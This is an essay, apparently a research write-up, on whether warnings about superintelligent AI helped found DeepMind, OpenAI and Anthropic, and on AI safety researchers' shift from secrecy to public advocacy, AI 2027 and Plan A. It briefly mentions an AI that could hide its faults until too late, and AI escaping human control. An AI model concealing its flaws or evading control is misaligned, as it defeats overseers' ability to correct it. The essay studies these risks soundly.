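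In 1939 only a government was likely to pay for an atomic bomb, so a letter to one president could plausibly matter a great deal. Private companies now do most frontier AI research, with money from investors and customers, and no single reader of a warning can start or stop it. Secrecy would also be harder for AI. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through one journal editor's office, yet a single laboratory in Paris could still wreck the first pact to withhold papers. Today's AI developers advertise their progress, so if everyone who warns about AI stopped tomorrow, their silence would hide very little. Someone in Flerov's position could learn about the work from the developers' announcements instead of inferring it from missing papers.

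A weapon is useful for the same reason it is frightening, so warning a general or a terrorist that a bomb could destroy a city may also give him a reason to want one. A warning that AI's builders may lose control of it also gives them a reason for restraint, which a warning about a bomb does not. The comparison with the bomb is much closer when the warning is that a rival could use AI to dominate everyone else.

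These cases are also a biased sample, because people remember them for what happened next. Few remember the warnings Szilard gave in 1935, which his colleagues dismissed. A warning that persuaded someone not to build a weapon would be even harder to find, since it would leave no weapon and probably no written record. Some warnings that did prompt people to build weapons may also be missing, because people seldom write down where they got an idea. Investigators recovered Zawahiri's message only because his side lost a war. The historical record could therefore contain much the same cases whether one warning in two prompts someone to act or only one in a thousand.

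## Did fear of superintelligent AI help to found DeepMind and OpenAI?

People who argue that warnings about AI have backfired usually cite the founding of DeepMind in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015. Founders of both companies believed that superintelligent AI could be catastrophic, and then set out to build very powerful AI. In a post on 3 February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligent machines for some twenty years, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically any intellectual task a person can. Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

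Altman may have been teasing. He also suggested that Yudkowsky, who had cried alone late at night after OpenAI was created, might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize, and *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) points out that this could be read as trolling. And Altman had something to gain by sharing responsibility with his best-known critic. Still, he was there when OpenAI began, and there is other evidence about each of his three claims.

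### DeepMind's first investors

According to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten the singularity, the moment when machines outthink people and change becomes too fast to predict. He helped to found the Singularity Institute in 2000 for that purpose. Within a few years he had concluded that a superintelligent machine would probably be disastrous unless somebody first learned how to give it the right goals.

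Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, moved in the same circles, and Hagey describes Yudkowsky's influence on him. In interviews quoted in *What is superintelligence?* (2016), Legg called superintelligent AI "the number one risk for this century". But a hopeful book seems to have done more than fear did to bring him into the field. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023 that he had formed his views around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. Legg expected researchers to find algorithms that could use them, because such algorithms would become more and more valuable. According to Time, he took his forecast of human-level AI seriously enough to go back to university in 2003 for a doctorate.

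In 2009 Shane Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London, and the next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Their mission was to develop AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis has since said that he and Legg were already thinking at the time about how to keep such systems understandable and controllable.

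Yudkowsky helped Hassabis and Legg find their first large investor. In August 2010, he introduced them to Peter Thiel at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky, Thiel and Kurzweil had started four years earlier. The reporter Cade Metz recounts in *Genius Makers* (2021) that Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, caught Thiel's attention by talking about chess and pitched the company afterwards. Thiel's venture firm invested about £1.4 million.

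This is good evidence that people who were warning about AI helped DeepMind, because few other investors in 2010 would have backed a company that aimed to build AGI. But Yudkowsky helped by making an introduction, and nothing in the story suggests that hearing about the danger persuaded Thiel to invest. A group that was only enthusiastic about AI could have held the same conference and made the same introduction.

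Fear played a clearer part in a later investment. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Hassabis told Musk in 2012 that AI might threaten humanity, and Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind partly to monitor it. The warning that brought in this money came from a developer, and the sum was small compared with the $400 million Google paid for the company in 2014.

### Altman's email to Musk

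Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that a machine much cleverer than people could be extremely hard to control, and that an intelligence explosion might produce one very quickly. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He also called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and, according to the *Superintelligence FAQ*, gave $10 million to study the danger.

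Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, published two blog posts on the subject in early 2015. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's book. He also wrote that progress might look slow "and then all of a sudden go vertical" as software improved itself.

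In his second post, reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, Altman asked governments to regulate the technology. He suggested that, beyond a certain point, self-improving software should need a person to intervene before each new iteration. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. So Altman knew the arguments well and repeated them in public, though he also wrote that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys".

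On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, and *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* both reproduce it. Altman wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit to ensure the technology belonged to the world. Musk replied within two hours that it was probably worth a conversation.

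A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan, which became a trial exhibit. The new lab would try to create the first general AI, and safety would be "a first-class requirement". In the same email, Altman advised waiting until the lab had got going before releasing a letter about regulation (Field, *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*). He had thus considered both asking governments to restrain AI developers and becoming a developer himself, and he gave priority to becoming a developer.

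By the definitions used here, Bostrom's book and Altman's blog posts were warnings. In the email, Altman argued for a race, though in private. Bostrom had not told anyone to beat Google to superintelligence, and Altman added that step himself. But it is hard to imagine him proposing a Manhattan Project for a technology he thought would be merely useful.

### Fear of Google

Musk had a particular reason to worry about Google. He testified in April 2026 that its co-founder Larry Page had predicted an AI utopia and called him a "specieist", meaning someone prejudiced in favour of his own species over intelligent machines. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of that insult (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He dated the quarrel to 2015, though Isaacson dates it to 2013. One reader of the email archive doubts that the quarrel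 mattered so much, arguing that people like Musk want to do the most important thing and think they can do it best, so he would have found some other complaint about whoever was ahead.

Musk's private emails suggest that his fear was real, whatever else drove him. In November 2015 he wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". He suggested calling the lab Freemind, in contrast to what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". By February 2016 DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". That December, his fear that OpenAI wasn't catching up with DeepMind had become a reason to hurry. He wondered whether making OpenAI a nonprofit had been a mistake, because "sense of urgency is not as high", though he and Altman had chosen that structure partly to keep the lab from being driven by profit.

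Yudkowsky and Bostrom warned mainly about AI that nobody could control, while Altman and Musk wrote much more about who would control it. Scott Alexander noticed this difference in his December 2015 essay *Should AI be open*. He discussed Altman's argument that many AIs would be safer than one because they could stop the occasional bad actor, and complained that everyone kept talking about who would "use" a superhuman intelligence, "as if it were a microwave".

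A few weeks later, someone whose name the court papers redact sent Musk a link to that essay and told him that OpenAI's plan to publish its work might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, correctly summarised the worry that, if AI could improve very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, although sharing its work was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup". In this exchange, the warning about an intelligence explosion changed the founders' thinking about what to publish, but neither Sutskever nor Musk suggested building more slowly.

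They also knew that their own plan might backfire. In April 2016 Musk asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, to sell OpenAI an early unit of a new supercomputer. Musk described the lab's goal as safe AGI, "and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

The trial did not settle why OpenAI was founded. In May 2026 a unanimous jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), so the court never ruled on whether the company had betrayed its founding purpose. The testimony is weak evidence because both sides had a stake in how the founding was described. Musk needed OpenAI to have been a charity with a noble mission. Altman testified that he and his co-founders started it partly because they thought no one person should control AGI (Fortune, 2026), which helped him portray Musk as the person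 who wanted control. The 2015 emails are more reliable, since the two men wrote them before they fell out. But Musk was very rich and had said publicly that he feared AI, so Altman had good reason to appeal to that fear when he wrote to him.

### Recruits and recollections

Altman and Musk used a different pitch to attract researchers. Musk wrote in December 2015 that the whole point of the launch announcement was "to attract top talent". In the opening paragraphs they drafted, he and Altman promised AI that would benefit humanity and spread power widely, and did not mention that it might kill everyone. Greg Brockman, another founder, wanted to shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company".

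OpenAI's idealistic pitch to researchers worked. When DeepMind prepared large counteroffers on the day of the launch, Altman told Musk that the recruits were joking that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. One founding researcher had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, according to an email that Brockman sent in February 2016, while OpenAI was paying its founding team $275,000 plus stock in Y Combinator. OpenAI's idealism probably persuaded recruits to accept much lower pay, but the ideals it offered them were openness and public benefit. Fear of superintelligence helped to recruit them mostly by persuading Altman and Musk to start the lab.

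Legg told Time that he often talked to DeepMind's applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and what could go wrong, to see how they reacted, and that many found the subject "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, who became the company's chief operating officer, said the conversations made her worry about her children's future, but she took the job. It would be useful to know how many applicants turned down jobs after hearing these warnings, but company histories rarely mention such people.

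Founders' later accounts are a poor guide to what moved them at the time. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman recalled how "unreasonably optimistic" everyone looked in the early photographs, and credited the company with pioneering practical work on AI safety. That is hard to reconcile with his 2015 posts, in which he considered a good outcome possible but "not the default case". By December 2022 he was tweeting that the benefits could be so amazing that overcoming the challenges was well worth it. His hopes had grown while he built the technology, and by then he had a much larger stake in them. The change fits the suspicion that people remember the benefits mentioned in a warning longer than the dangers, though Altman may have seen things that reassured him.

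### Anthropic

Anthropic began in 2021 with seven people whom The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) describes as former OpenAI leaders. Amodei had talked with Legg about AGI safety on and off since around 2005. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become worried about AI through Yudkowsky's writing, led Anthropic's first big funding round. Concern about safety thus strongly influenced both who founded Anthropic and who funded it.

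But the founders had just spent years building some of the most capable language models in the world, so they hardly needed a warning to learn that the technology worked. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they would presumably have kept building it there. Their departure added another competitor, and in Gan's model an extra competitor can make all the others race harder.

### What was happening anyway

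In 2012 Sutskever and two colleagues at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton, entered a neural network in a contest to label photographs from the ImageNet collection. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up. They had trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. People could see that this was valuable without having any opinion about superintelligence. Google had started its own neural-network group, Google Brain, in 2011, and it bought the three men's company in 2013. Facebook opened an AI lab the same year.

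Legg made a similar point when asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast about DeepMind's effect. He thinks DeepMind did accelerate AI's capabilities, and he mentioned AlphaGo, its program for playing the board game Go, as something that changed people's minds. But he pointed out that DeepMind hadn't produced the ImageNet result, which had drawn heavy investment into the field. Researchers about to publish an idea often find that somebody else has nearly the same one, so he expects that much of what DeepMind did would have happened before long anyway. Legg has an obvious reason to prefer this conclusion, since otherwise he has hastened what he once called the century's greatest risk.

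The figures on computing power partly support him. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) published, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics chips and Facebook's lab 15,000 to 20,000, compared with OpenAI's 600. He also reported that Google had recently used a hundred times the usual computing power to optimise the design of a neural network, a job that normally took researchers a lot of time. Google, whose co-founder had reportedly brushed off the warnings, was therefore already automating a small part of AI research.

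Without OpenAI, most of its early researchers would have worked on AI somewhere else. In an email about salaries, Brockman discussed rival offers from Google, Facebook and DeepMind. OpenAI's founding mostly moved talented people between employers, although it also started a bidding war that may have attracted others to the field.

The case for a larger effect rests on what OpenAI did with those people. It committed early to making language models much bigger, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which brought in a great deal of money and forced its rivals to hurry. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017. By 2021 Google also had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but had not released it to the public. If OpenAI had not existed, the same technology would probably have been around for a while without setting off the same rush of investment and competition.

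It is unclear whether OpenAI would have existed if nobody had feared superintelligent AI. In *Sam Altman says he 'stalked' his OpenAI cofounder* (Dyos, 2025), Altman says that in 2014 people were afraid even to talk to him about AGI, so he can't have had many imitators. Musk's money mattered too. He wanted to announce a commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. He gave roughly $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), nearly four times what he donated for studying the danger. Altman called him a "critical contributor" even while defending himself against Musk's lawsuit. On the other hand, Altman was one of the best-connected investors in Silicon Valley and clearly wanted to do something big. With AI advancing quickly, he might well have started an AI company a year or two later for ordinary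 commercial reasons.

### The safety research they brought with them

If its founders had never heard the warnings, the AI industry might have started later and cared less about safety. As a condition of its sale, DeepMind made Google promise to set up an AI ethics board. Legg says the company always had an AGI safety group, and that its papers gave the subject some credibility. The group's first hire, in about 2013, would only work on safety part-time because he feared that giving up his other research would hurt his career. If DeepMind's founders hadn't cared about safety, somebody else would have had to make the field respectable.

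OpenAI's founders also planned for safety. In October 2015 Altman proposed a safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, and in November he proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. These plans show that the founders had listened to part of the warning, but not whether they would keep to the plans under competition. Within about a year, Musk was complaining about the lack of urgency.

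A method for training AI from human preferences shows why the benefit is hard to separate from the acceleration. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, published it in 2017. People compare pairs of a system's attempts at a task, a second model learns to predict which attempt they would choose, and the system is then trained to produce attempts that the second model scores highly. Altman has described the result as a rudimentary path to giving AI human values. The method later helped to turn language models that only continued a text into assistants that followed instructions, which made ChatGPT better behaved and much easier to sell.

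Legg said he didn't know whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for capabilities. The answer depends on how much safety research would have happened without these companies, and on whether safety research will be enough for the systems they have helped to create sooner. The warnings quite possibly sped up AI and also made it somewhat safer than it would otherwise have been at the same level of capability.

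### How much sooner?

The acceleration to expect from the warnings through OpenAI is roughly the chance that nobody would have founded such a lab without them, multiplied by how far OpenAI brought AI forward. Both numbers are guesses. The chance might be as low as 30%, if Altman would have found another motive and another backer, or as high as 80%, if Musk's fear was indispensable. Google announced LaMDA about a year after OpenAI's GPT-3, the language model that showed what scale could do, but OpenAI's example had probably spurred Google on, so the delay without OpenAI might have been longer. One to three years therefore seems a fair range. The low guesses give about four months of expected acceleration, and the high ones give almost two and a half years.

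DeepMind and Anthropic may add to the estimate, but we can't simply sum a figure for each company, because part of DeepMind's effect was to frighten Altman and Musk into founding OpenAI, which the calculation already counts. Allowing another year or so for DeepMind's own research and competition from Anthropic gives an upper limit of three or four years. About one year is a reasonable single guess, but anything from almost nothing to the upper limit fits the evidence.

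Better archives would narrow this range only a little. The founders heard the hopes and fears about AI together, often from the same people, and nobody can test what would have happened from 2010 on if they had encountered Kurzweil's optimism but not Yudkowsky's alarm. If the optimism alone would have led them to start these companies, the warnings deserve little of the blame, even if the companies sped up AI development by years.

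OpenAI may have hastened the first popular chatbot more than it will hasten AI that can do its own research. Sutskever argued in 2017 that neural networks had been the right idea all along and had needed fast enough hardware. If he was right, a lab that started two years after OpenAI would have had better chips and could have made the same progress in less time. OpenAI's two-year lead might then have shrunk to a few months by the time AI could take over the research.

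## Why did AI safety researchers once keep quiet, and why did they stop?

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI learned about dangerous superintelligence from books, blogs and conferences that were open to anyone. Soon after OpenAI's launch, many of the people who had spread the idea became more guarded. One of them later recalled that, around the time of a conference in early 2017, people went quiet about when advanced AI might arrive. They sounded frightened and rarely explained why. They mostly preferred talking to AI researchers rather than politicians or the press.

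The silence was never complete, since anyone could still buy Bostrom's book, and it came too late to keep the idea from the founders of either company. At best it could keep the idea from governments and from companies that hadn't yet joined in. Some people kept quiet to avoid giving away technical ideas, which may be a good reason to withhold a technical result but not a warning. Others feared exciting the interest of governments or rivals, and some didn't want to look foolish.

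### Technical ideas

The best-known case of secrecy is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, its director, Nate Soares (2018), announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep results inside the institute unless they decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety. MIRI was trying to clarify ideas such as "optimization" so that people could reason properly about AI smarter than themselves. Soares worried that the same clarity might help somebody build more powerful AI.

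Soares illustrated the worry with two examples from mathematics. In interval arithmetic, a computer carries a lower and an upper bound through a calculation to show how large the rounding error could be. This doesn't make the computer any faster, so a discovery of that sort would be safe to publish. But researchers relied on probability theory to invent machine learning that can recognize a cat in a photograph, even though the theory can't do that by itself. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which example its own discoveries would resemble, so Soares preferred to wait, possibly for a very long time.

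Soares also had practical reasons for secrecy. MIRI's researchers had been shying away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private. He admitted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism, and he expected these drawbacks to be substantial.

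In Bostrom's terms, MIRI feared idea hazards and data hazards from its own results, which differ from attention hazards. Soares wrote that MIRI wasn't trying to influence the wider field, but his reason was that most people who worried about AGI were already doing some kind of outreach, and he thought MIRI was better at research. He considered well-aimed outreach highly valuable, and MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) still had a section on its outreach. So the policy is poor evidence that MIRI thought warning the public was dangerous.

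Online debates about "timelines", or forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, dealt more directly with the attention hazard. One forum user reported being discouraged from publishing such a forecast because a real conversation about it might make AI come sooner. When others debated this in 2021, one participant thought talk of short timelines had already had this effect on a modest scale, by encouraging research on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size, data and computing power. In the participant's view, that research had encouraged OpenAI to build much larger models. The participant still thought public discussion had done more good than harm.

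This is one of the few concrete accounts of how talk might have sped up AI development, though it rests on one person's impression. OpenAI's leaders also had their own reasons to build bigger models, such as Sutskever's belief in faster hardware.

Another participant distinguished between saying that AI will come soon and saying why. A developer learns very little from a date, but can learn where to look from "soon, because this obscure method is about to work." Around 2014, somebody else had noticed that software made for pictures might also work on music if it treated the frequencies in a song as an image. The first paper they knew of that did something similar appeared in 2018. Posting the idea might have brought that paper forward by as much as four years, or nobody might have taken it up.

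### Governments, rivals and ridicule

The worry about governments was more about their motives than their know-how. In July 2019 the forum user Milan_Griffes (2019) linked to a critical essay called *The AI Timelines Scam* and shared a hostile summary of the prevailing view. According to the summary, people believed they had to discuss AI strategy in private so that others, such as DeepMind or China, "don't get the wrong ideas". It described such claims as based on scary stories and little evidence. But even one participant in the 2021 debate who thought forum posts were harmless made an exception for famous scientists and politicians. The participant thought that if one of them wrote in a newspaper that a focused project could build AGI today, it might contribute to a worldwide sprint.

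People who worried about AI also had friends at the companies building it and didn't want to lose them. In her 2022 essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace quoted Steven Byrnes, who expected a campaign for regulation to fail and to leave AI researchers seeing the safety community as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

Byrnes's list is as much about ridicule as hostility. Soares thought preaching about AI risk in 1998 would have done little good among serious thinkers, because the people who believed in the risk were still confused and scientists "can smell nonsense". As late as 2020, a technical agenda on AI and human extinction described itself as the only one known to its writers that discussed the possibility at length. One explanation it offered was that computer scientists had no tradition of writing about the harm their work might do.

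It is hard to know how much of the silence came from embarrassment. Someone who keeps quiet for fear of sounding like a crank can call their silence caution about hazards, and may sincerely believe it. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published a year-by-year forecast that he had meant to continue until AGI arrived. He stopped at 2026 because he "chickened out", as he put it in *AI 2027: What Superintelligence Looks Like* (Kokotajlo, 2025). That phrase could describe any of these fears.

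### Grace's essay

By 2022, AI safety researchers were keeping quiet about remedies as well as dangers. Grace agreed with another writer that there was a "quasi-taboo" on slowing AI down. People who had spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly benevolent superintelligence dismissed persuading others to wait as far too ambitious. In an essay published on 22 December 2022, Grace went through the reasons she had heard against slowing AI down and found most of them weak.

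She thought people pictured either terrorism or a world government when they heard "slow down AI". Slowing down could also mean less funding, or agreement among developers about when to hold a system back. Societies often restrain valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s until the 2000s. Hardly any country pursues human cloning, even though countries have no explicit agreement against it.

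She did not find outsiders hard to convince either. She had never had trouble discussing the danger with strangers, including a driver in Santiago and a makeup artist. In surveys, the median machine-learning researcher already put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%.

Grace used a simple game to respond to the fear of losing a race. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. A player spends 1 unit to build, and one who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. If either player builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which both lose 10. In her example that chance is 50%, and each player does best by building only if the other does.

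Her numbers also show where that stops being true. A player who builds alone gains 9 if all goes well and loses 11 if it doesn't, so building alone loses on average once the chance of disaster passes 45%. A player whose rival is already building loses 10 by holding back, either way, and loses 1 or 11 by joining in, so joining in remains the better choice until that chance passes 90%. Between 45% and 90%, two players who can't talk may race merely because each expects the other to. Grace stressed that her numbers were made up. But if the real situation lies in that range, silence has a drawback, because rivals who want to hold back have to tell each other so.

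The essay appeared three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, though Grace had been making these arguments for many months. A researcher who had read an early draft later guessed that it had been very influential, and remembered a large shift around that time towards trying to slow AI down. ChatGPT probably caused much of this shift. Once anyone could talk to a capable AI, discussing such systems revealed less, and worrying about them sounded less foolish. But the fear of exciting governments had, if anything, become more reasonable, because governments were now paying attention.

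### Speaking up

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter argued that such decisions shouldn't be left to unelected technology leaders. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its organisers said that people found it difficult to voice such concerns and that they wanted to show how many experts shared them. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed, which made the subject much harder to dismiss as a fringe concern. *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023), published in Time, argued that the AI race differs from an ordinary arms race because the winner may be the AI rather than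 one of the sides.

MIRI changed course more sharply than most. Soares and Yudkowsky felt that their technical research had failed, and in 2024 the institute turned towards policy and public outreach. One reader of MIRI's strategy update summarized the reasoning as being that someone has to slow the development of more powerful AI if nobody can speed up safety research. In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

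MIRI remained cautious about technical ideas, however. That November, its researchers proposed a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. MIRI could consistently warn everyone about the danger while trying to keep the methods from spreading.

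Other writers published detailed accounts of what might happen. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, understood what was coming, and he set out to describe what they saw. MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought argued for early preparation, because some decisions, such as who controls the much cleverer AI that an intelligence explosion would produce, have to be made before that AI can help.

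Kokotajlo finally continued his forecast in April 2025 with four co-writers. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario that describes, date by date, how AI might come to automate its own development. The five writers hoped to start a broad conversation about where AI was heading and how to steer it. They also wanted to commit themselves to concrete predictions and get their critics to do the same, so that people could check years later who had been right.

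*AI 2027* anticipates the charge that its story might help bring about what it describes. A footnote, quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, says that some people mix prediction and recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. "We emphatically are not doing this," the writers add, and they hope that none of it will happen. There is little reason to doubt their intentions, but a forecast can encourage a race whatever its writers hope. Reboot's *The future is constructed not predicted* points out that predicting the future also affects it, and asks why such an important hope was buried in a footnote.

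They also risked looking foolish. Clara, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, told him that parts of the scenario had felt like science fiction even to her. A commentary on MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* page predicted that people would later think the story was too fast, because 2027 was only the most likely year and the median forecast was around 2030 or 2031. In November 2025 the scenario's team added a note to clear up this misunderstanding. According to a feed of the AI Futures Project's posts, the team published an update a year later titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

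### From forecast to plan

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a second long scenario in July 2026. The group's announcement, *AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026), calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments together delay it until 2040.

Kokotajlo explained the plan in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published later that month. The two countries would agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, and each would check that the other was keeping to the deal. He argued that verification is feasible because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect. AI would keep improving until the mid-2030s, then pause at roughly the level of the best human experts while researchers worked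 out how to make more capable AI safe. He thinks this research will take much longer than a few months, partly because a sufficiently clever AI could hide its faults until it was too late to fix them.

Computing power would build up during the delay, so if the deal collapsed, the race could resume at ten or even a hundred times its former scale. The plan is therefore to destroy the data centres built after the agreement if it breaks down. The team put the chance of anything like Plan A at only 5–20%, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it happens. He told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that it was still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

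Plan A also reverses MIRI's old policy. Kokotajlo wants AI companies to publish "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders could then check what the companies were doing and what values they were training into their AI. The subtitle of Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) is "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Openness would also help laggards catch up, which Kokotajlo counts as a benefit because it would stop a few companies or one government from monopolising the technology. But it is a benefit only if the deal slows everyone down. Without a deal, openness would give every competitor the methods that MIRI once worried about spreading.

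Scott Alexander's writing shows how far opinion had moved. In 2022 Grace answered his list of reasons to dislike slowing AI down. Four years later, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he described the plan as a wish list and a positive vision. The AI Futures Project has since become more involved in ordinary politics. It published proposals for American regulation in August, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. One rule he favours would require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research.

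### What silence costs

The simplest argument against silence is that enthusiasts like Kurzweil talk about very powerful AI anyway. If the people who see the danger say nothing, officials and investors will hear about the technology mostly from people who want to build it.

Partial silence may even be worse than speaking openly. During the quiet years, people worried about AI kept talking to AI researchers, many of whom were their friends, and said little to politicians. By the asymmetric-audience argument, they should have done the opposite. A government that hasn't been warned can also be taken by surprise. In *AI 2027*, the public learns of a dangerous system only when a whistleblower leaks a memo to a newspaper, and by then a Chinese rival is two months behind and the company feels unable to stop.

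Preparation also requires publicity. A treaty like Plan A depends on devices that can show what a data centre is doing without exposing its secrets, and Kokotajlo wants engineers to start building and testing them now. It would be hard to recruit those engineers, or to get a legislature to pay them, without explaining why the devices are necessary.

Secrecy also made the beliefs of people worried about AI less reliable. In an online discussion of the secrecy about AGI timelines, one participant compared the community to a herd running from a jaguar. Most of the animals run because the others are running, which is sensible if the leaders saw something, but the community's leaders wouldn't say what they had seen. Outsiders had even less reason to trust them. One writer described telling someone that experts expected AGI soon for reasons they couldn't reveal without helping people build it.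 The listener admired this as a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it.

### The case for having kept quiet

However, researchers could later reverse a decision to keep quiet, unlike a decision to issue a warning. In 2018 they had no ChatGPT to point to, and most officials would probably have ignored a warning about superintelligence. The few who took an interest might well have been looking for an advantage over another country. Silence therefore did little to delay preparation during those years, and it may have been worthwhile if it kept even one government or large company from joining the race early.

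In the 2021 debate, one participant also argued that staying quiet could still help, because most AI companies didn't yet believe that making models bigger would keep working and open discussion could persuade them. Someone answered the objection that it was too late for secrecy by saying there could be other ideas left to protect.

This defence is much weaker after November 2022, when ChatGPT did more to persuade those companies than any essay could have. But some kinds of caution may still have been useful. The writers who broke the silence did more than warn that people might lose control of AI. *AI 2027* includes dates, computing budgets and an account of how a company could pull ahead of its competitors by automating its own research. A less detailed warning might have prompted much of the same preparation while drawing less attention to what a company could gain. Kokotajlo's group can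 reasonably reply that people can't test a vague plan. Lawfare's podcast on Plan A describes the method as "scenario scrutiny", in which the writers work through a policy in detail to find out whether it could succeed.

Detail about the race with China is harder to defend. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement observed that Plan A assumes American leaders will come to see AI as inseparable from competition with China, though most politicians treat the two as separate issues. A treaty to end the race makes sense only to an official who accepts that there is one, but he may then prefer to try to win it. The commenter thought he might simply take over the AI companies. Silence would have avoided that risk as long as nobody else connected AI with competition with China, but others were already publicly calling for the United States to beat China, and an official who heard only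 from them would have known about the race without knowing a treaty had been proposed.

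## What did policymakers take from the scenarios of 2024 and 2025?

By the time Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, officials in Washington had been hearing for about seven years that the United States must beat China at AI. Kokotajlo and his co-writers published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Both texts reached a wide audience with the forecast that AI would soon take over AI research, and both presented it as part of a contest with China. Reading either one could make an official more afraid of losing control of AI or of losing to Beijing.

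### The case for winning

Aschenbrenner based his forecast on trends in AI development. He estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms were adding a similar gain, which together multiplied effective computing power by roughly ten each year. He also expected developers to remove obvious handicaps, for instance by turning chatbots into agents that can use tools. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-schooler. He argued that another jump of that size by 2027 could produce models able to do the work of an AI researcher.

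Aschenbrenner wrote in his chapter summary that hundreds of millions of these systems could then automate AI research, compressing a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He also wrote that nobody knew how to control AI much smarter than people, and that things could easily go badly wrong during a rapid intelligence explosion. He thought developers might need to pause for six months partway through to make sure their systems were safe.

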